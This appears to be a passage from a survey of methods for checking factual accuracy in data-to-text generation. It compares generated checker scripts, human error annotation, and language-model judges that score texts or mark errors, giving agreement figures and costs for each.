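Across all four models, the scripts rejected 9% of the true statements and accepted 8% of the false ones, so they were hardly biased in either direction. Eida and colleagues call the automatic scores conservative lower bounds because 172 of the 211 disagreements were true statements that the scripts rejected, but the sample contained four times as many true statements as false ones. For a system with only 20% true statements, the same error rates would give a score of about 25%, which is too high.

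Many of the checker's mistakes were simple. Most of the unexpected failures came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose scripts often treated "most" as "all". One rejected the statement that most employees had a rating of at least 4.0 because a single employee had 3.8. Another rejected the statement that every player was a guard, center or forward, listing all 15 players as violations although each had one of those positions. In at least eight cases, a script reported no violations and still returned false.

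Because each model wrote its own checker, the automatic score depends on both how well the model writes true statements and how well it writes checkers. Llama 3.1 8B's scripts accepted only 46.7% of its sampled statements, about ten points fewer than people did. Scripts can also accept false statements. For example, a model that treats "most" as including exactly half may write a false statement and then a script that confirms it. Using one strong model to write every checker would make the comparison fairer, and testing its scripts on statements with known answers would reveal some of the remaining mistakes.

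Missing tables affect the comparison too. GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78 of the 100 tables. It produced no usable statements for nine, in some cases because it used up its token limit while reasoning, and another 13 were lost at the checking stage. The automatic check rated 87% of its statements on the remaining tables true. If every statement about the missing tables had been false, the figure would have been 68%, slightly below the 71% for Llama 3.1 70B. That assumption is extreme, but comparing the models only on tables they all completed would have avoided the problem.

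The tables were also unusually clean. The prompt for generating them ruled out currency symbols, percent signs and commas within numbers, all of which are common on Wikipedia and in scientific papers. A script written without access to the cells relies on a guess about whether a column contains "yes", "Y" or "true". A program also can't check whether Canada won "narrowly" until someone decides what margin counts as narrow.

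### How people mark errors

To find out which errors a check misses, researchers need a list of the errors each text contains. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a procedure for making one. Three annotators read each text, mark the exact words that are wrong, classify each error and correct it. The researchers then combine the three sets of annotations by majority vote.

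The types are:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | A player "scored 20 points" but scored 10 |
| Name | The wrong player, team, place or day of the week |
| Word | One team "out-scored" another but had the lower score |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the opposing team, which suggests he played for it |
| Not checkable | A player's average for the season so far, which would take too long to work out |
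| Other | Anything else, such as a nonsensical phrase |

In "Canada obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico", the word "fewer" would be a word error. Swapping the two countries would also fix the sentence, but that takes two corrections, and annotators must use as few as possible. This rule keeps error counts comparable. For example, if a sentence gives one player's points and rebounds to another, annotators count one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers.

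Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world, even if the system had no data about it. A system that correctly guesses a team's next opponent makes no error under this rule. The same guess would usually be unfaithful under ToTTo's definition. A check can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other.

The procedure is slow. Eighteen crowd workers tried the qualifying test, which required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text, and only three passed and took on the main task. Each spent about 25 minutes on a story of around 300 words. Checking a story cost about $30, including fees. The workers found 418 errors in 21 computer-written basketball stories, about 20 per story.

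The three annotators agreed well on the type of error (Fleiss' kappa was 0.79), but even careful annotators overlooked some errors. All three marked 124 of the 184 number errors in the same way, but only 29 of the 80 word errors. When one annotator disagreed, it was most often because they had not marked the error.

Thomson and Reiter used the marked stories to test an older automatic check, which extracts facts from basketball summaries and looks them up in the statistics. Researchers had used this check to report accuracies above 90%. Thomson and Reiter found that an extended version caught only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and could not detect the other types of error.

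They then invited other researchers to do better. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report the results on 30 new stories containing 622 errors. Recall here is the share of the marked errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reports that were real errors. The best automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used fixed rules to write true sentences from the game data, picked those most similar to the sentence under test, and had a language model compare them. The best method overall, from Laval University, used software to highlight possible errors and then had one person mark the text:

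| Type of error | Best automatic method: recall | Precision | Software plus one person: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 75% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Number | 78% | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| Word | 51% | 48% | 68% | 73% |
| Context | 0% | – | 75% | 40% |
| Not checkable | 0% | – | 24% | 39% |
| All errors | 69% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

The best automatic method missed about half of the word errors, the type that includes "fewer" in the medal sentence. It found no context errors because it checked one sentence at a time.

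All the automatic methods together missed 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, including a claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen were in claims about the "only other" player to reach some total, which require checking every player on the team and everyone the text has already mentioned. As Thomson and Reiter point out, complex errors will make up a larger share as systems learn to avoid the simple ones.

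These methods are older than today's language models, so the recall figures are a poor guide to what is possible now. The marked stories are still useful because researchers can use them to test for each type of error separately.

### Language models that give scores

Researchers can also give a language model the data, the text and the instructions written for human raters, and ask for a score. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, compared four such judges with human raters. Each input was a set of two to seven facts. Some sets were true, some had their names swapped, and some were entirely fictional, so a system could not rely on facts from its training data.

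One question asked whether a text contained only information from the input. These are the average answers for the six English systems that described all the inputs, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| System | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.66 | 6.80 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.60 | 6.83 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.31 | 6.74 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.56 | 6.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.31 | 5.92 |

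The judges scored every system higher than people did, and their scores for the top five spanned only 0.23 points, compared with 1.10 for people's scores. But the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two systems, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation was also 0.94 for a question about omissions. These results from six systems are encouraging evidence that judges can rank systems, but the judges' scores can't be used to estimate a system's accuracy. For single texts, the correlations between judges and people were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

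BERTScore did much worse on the same systems. Its ranking did not correlate positively with the human rankings for accuracy, but it did for grammar and fluency. METEOR's ranking also agreed significantly with the human rankings for grammar and fluency.

The human scores are not a perfect standard either. RDFpyrealb, which uses only handwritten rules, came last for grammar and fluency, and the language-model judges tended to rank its accuracy higher than people did. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward writing may have lowered people's accuracy ratings. People also rated older human-written references as less accurate than the texts of five of the seven systems tested on the same inputs, which is a further reason to doubt metrics that treat such references as ideal answers.

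### Language models that mark errors

A judge can also mark individual errors, as Thomson and Reiter's annotators do. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had GPT-4 list each error in a text, quote the words containing it, give a reason and label it as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. In their example, the data for a phone lists a 320x240-pixel display and the colours black, blue and grey. A display of "320x320" is incorrect, "produced in Finland" is not checkable, and "available in black color" is misleading because it leaves out the other two colours.

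They applied this to 2,000 texts by four language models, and crowd workers marked the same texts. GPT-4 found more errors for every model, but it ranked all four in the same order as people did. The two agreed much less on where the errors were:

| Level at which error counts were compared | GPT-4 and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Whole texts | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Averages for each subject area | 0.93 | 0.85 |

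GPT-4 and the crowd workers each marked about 21% of the words as errors, but they agreed on both the word and the error category for only about 6%. GPT-4 was nearly as consistent with people as people were with one another, but people's agreement on individual words was itself low.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, mark errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The researchers inspected a sample of marks without knowing which model had made them. Half of the sample came from a separate task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, and 56.4% of those from models that reason before answering. In a similar sample of crowd workers' marks on the data descriptions, they judged 45% correct.

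The researchers sampled each category equally, which gave rare categories extra weight, so these percentages are not the precision of all marks. Some of the rejected marks also identified a real problem but gave it the wrong label. Of the 108 marks from crowd workers, 49 were fully correct and another 17 were wrong only in the label.

The crowd workers' errors make it hard to score the models. Of the characters in model marks that the researchers accepted as correct, crowd workers had marked only 24% with the same category and 51% with any category. A test that treated the workers' marks as the truth would have counted many of the models' correct marks as false alarms. Paying less for error marking seems to be a false economy here. The crowd marking cost about $0.50 per text, compared with $30 for each of the longer basketball stories, which had three annotators each.

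The models mistakenly flagged harmless rounding as misleading and marked opinions such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. More seriously, they sometimes misread the data, for example by reporting that it had no wind speeds when it did.

The instructions given to the model also affected its results. In a preliminary test, removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's overlap with the researchers' error marks from 0.20 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model to reason first cut it to 0.09, because the model often found an argument for leaving an error unmarked.

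All these judges date from early 2025 or before, and current models can probably read the data more reliably. But in the 2026 comparison by Priyanka and colleagues, two judges missed nearly all of the plausible additions that people found. Onderková and Dušek write in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that model judges and trained metrics have limited reliability, especially for inferences. They cite FreshTab, a 2025 study they ran with two colleagues on newly collected tables.

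Some researchers have also stopped using crowd workers as the standard. For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three of the project's researchers marked the errors for comparison with model judges, because they considered the task too complex for crowdsourcing. They have more expertise than most crowd workers but are not independent of the systems they check.

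### Which method suits which error

A program is the best choice for checking a claim with an exact meaning, such as a total or a comparison. It can't catch sentences that are literally true but misleading in context, so a person or a language model has to read for those. Marking errors in the text can't reveal omissions, because there are no words to mark. To find omissions, an evaluator needs questions written from the table or a separate score for coverage.

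None of the methods needs a reference for the text being checked, but their costs differ. Having a person carefully check one basketball story costs as much as using o3-mini to mark errors in about 8,000 shorter texts.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Needs a reference? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers (Data-QuestEval) | Wrong facts, unsupported facts and omissions, if a question covers them | Only to train the question models | Training and running the question models | An error that no question covers goes unnoticed |
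| Programs (STAT-TO-TEXT) | Wrong numbers, totals, comparisons and words such as "most" | No | One generated script for every 20 statements | Scripts can fail or contain mistakes, and vague claims have no exact test |
| Model judges that give scores (GEM) | Unsupported information and omissions, but not where they are | No | Under $60 in fees for 11,520 texts, with three paid judges and one run locally | Scores are too high and bunched near the top |
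| Model judges that mark errors (Kasner and colleagues) | Contradictions, unsupported claims and misleading wording | No | $3.60 to $10.50 per 1,000 texts | Many false alarms and wrong categories |
| Three people marking errors (Thomson and Reiter) | Wrong numbers, names and words, and misleading context | No | About $30 per 300-word text | Slow, and individual annotators miss errors |
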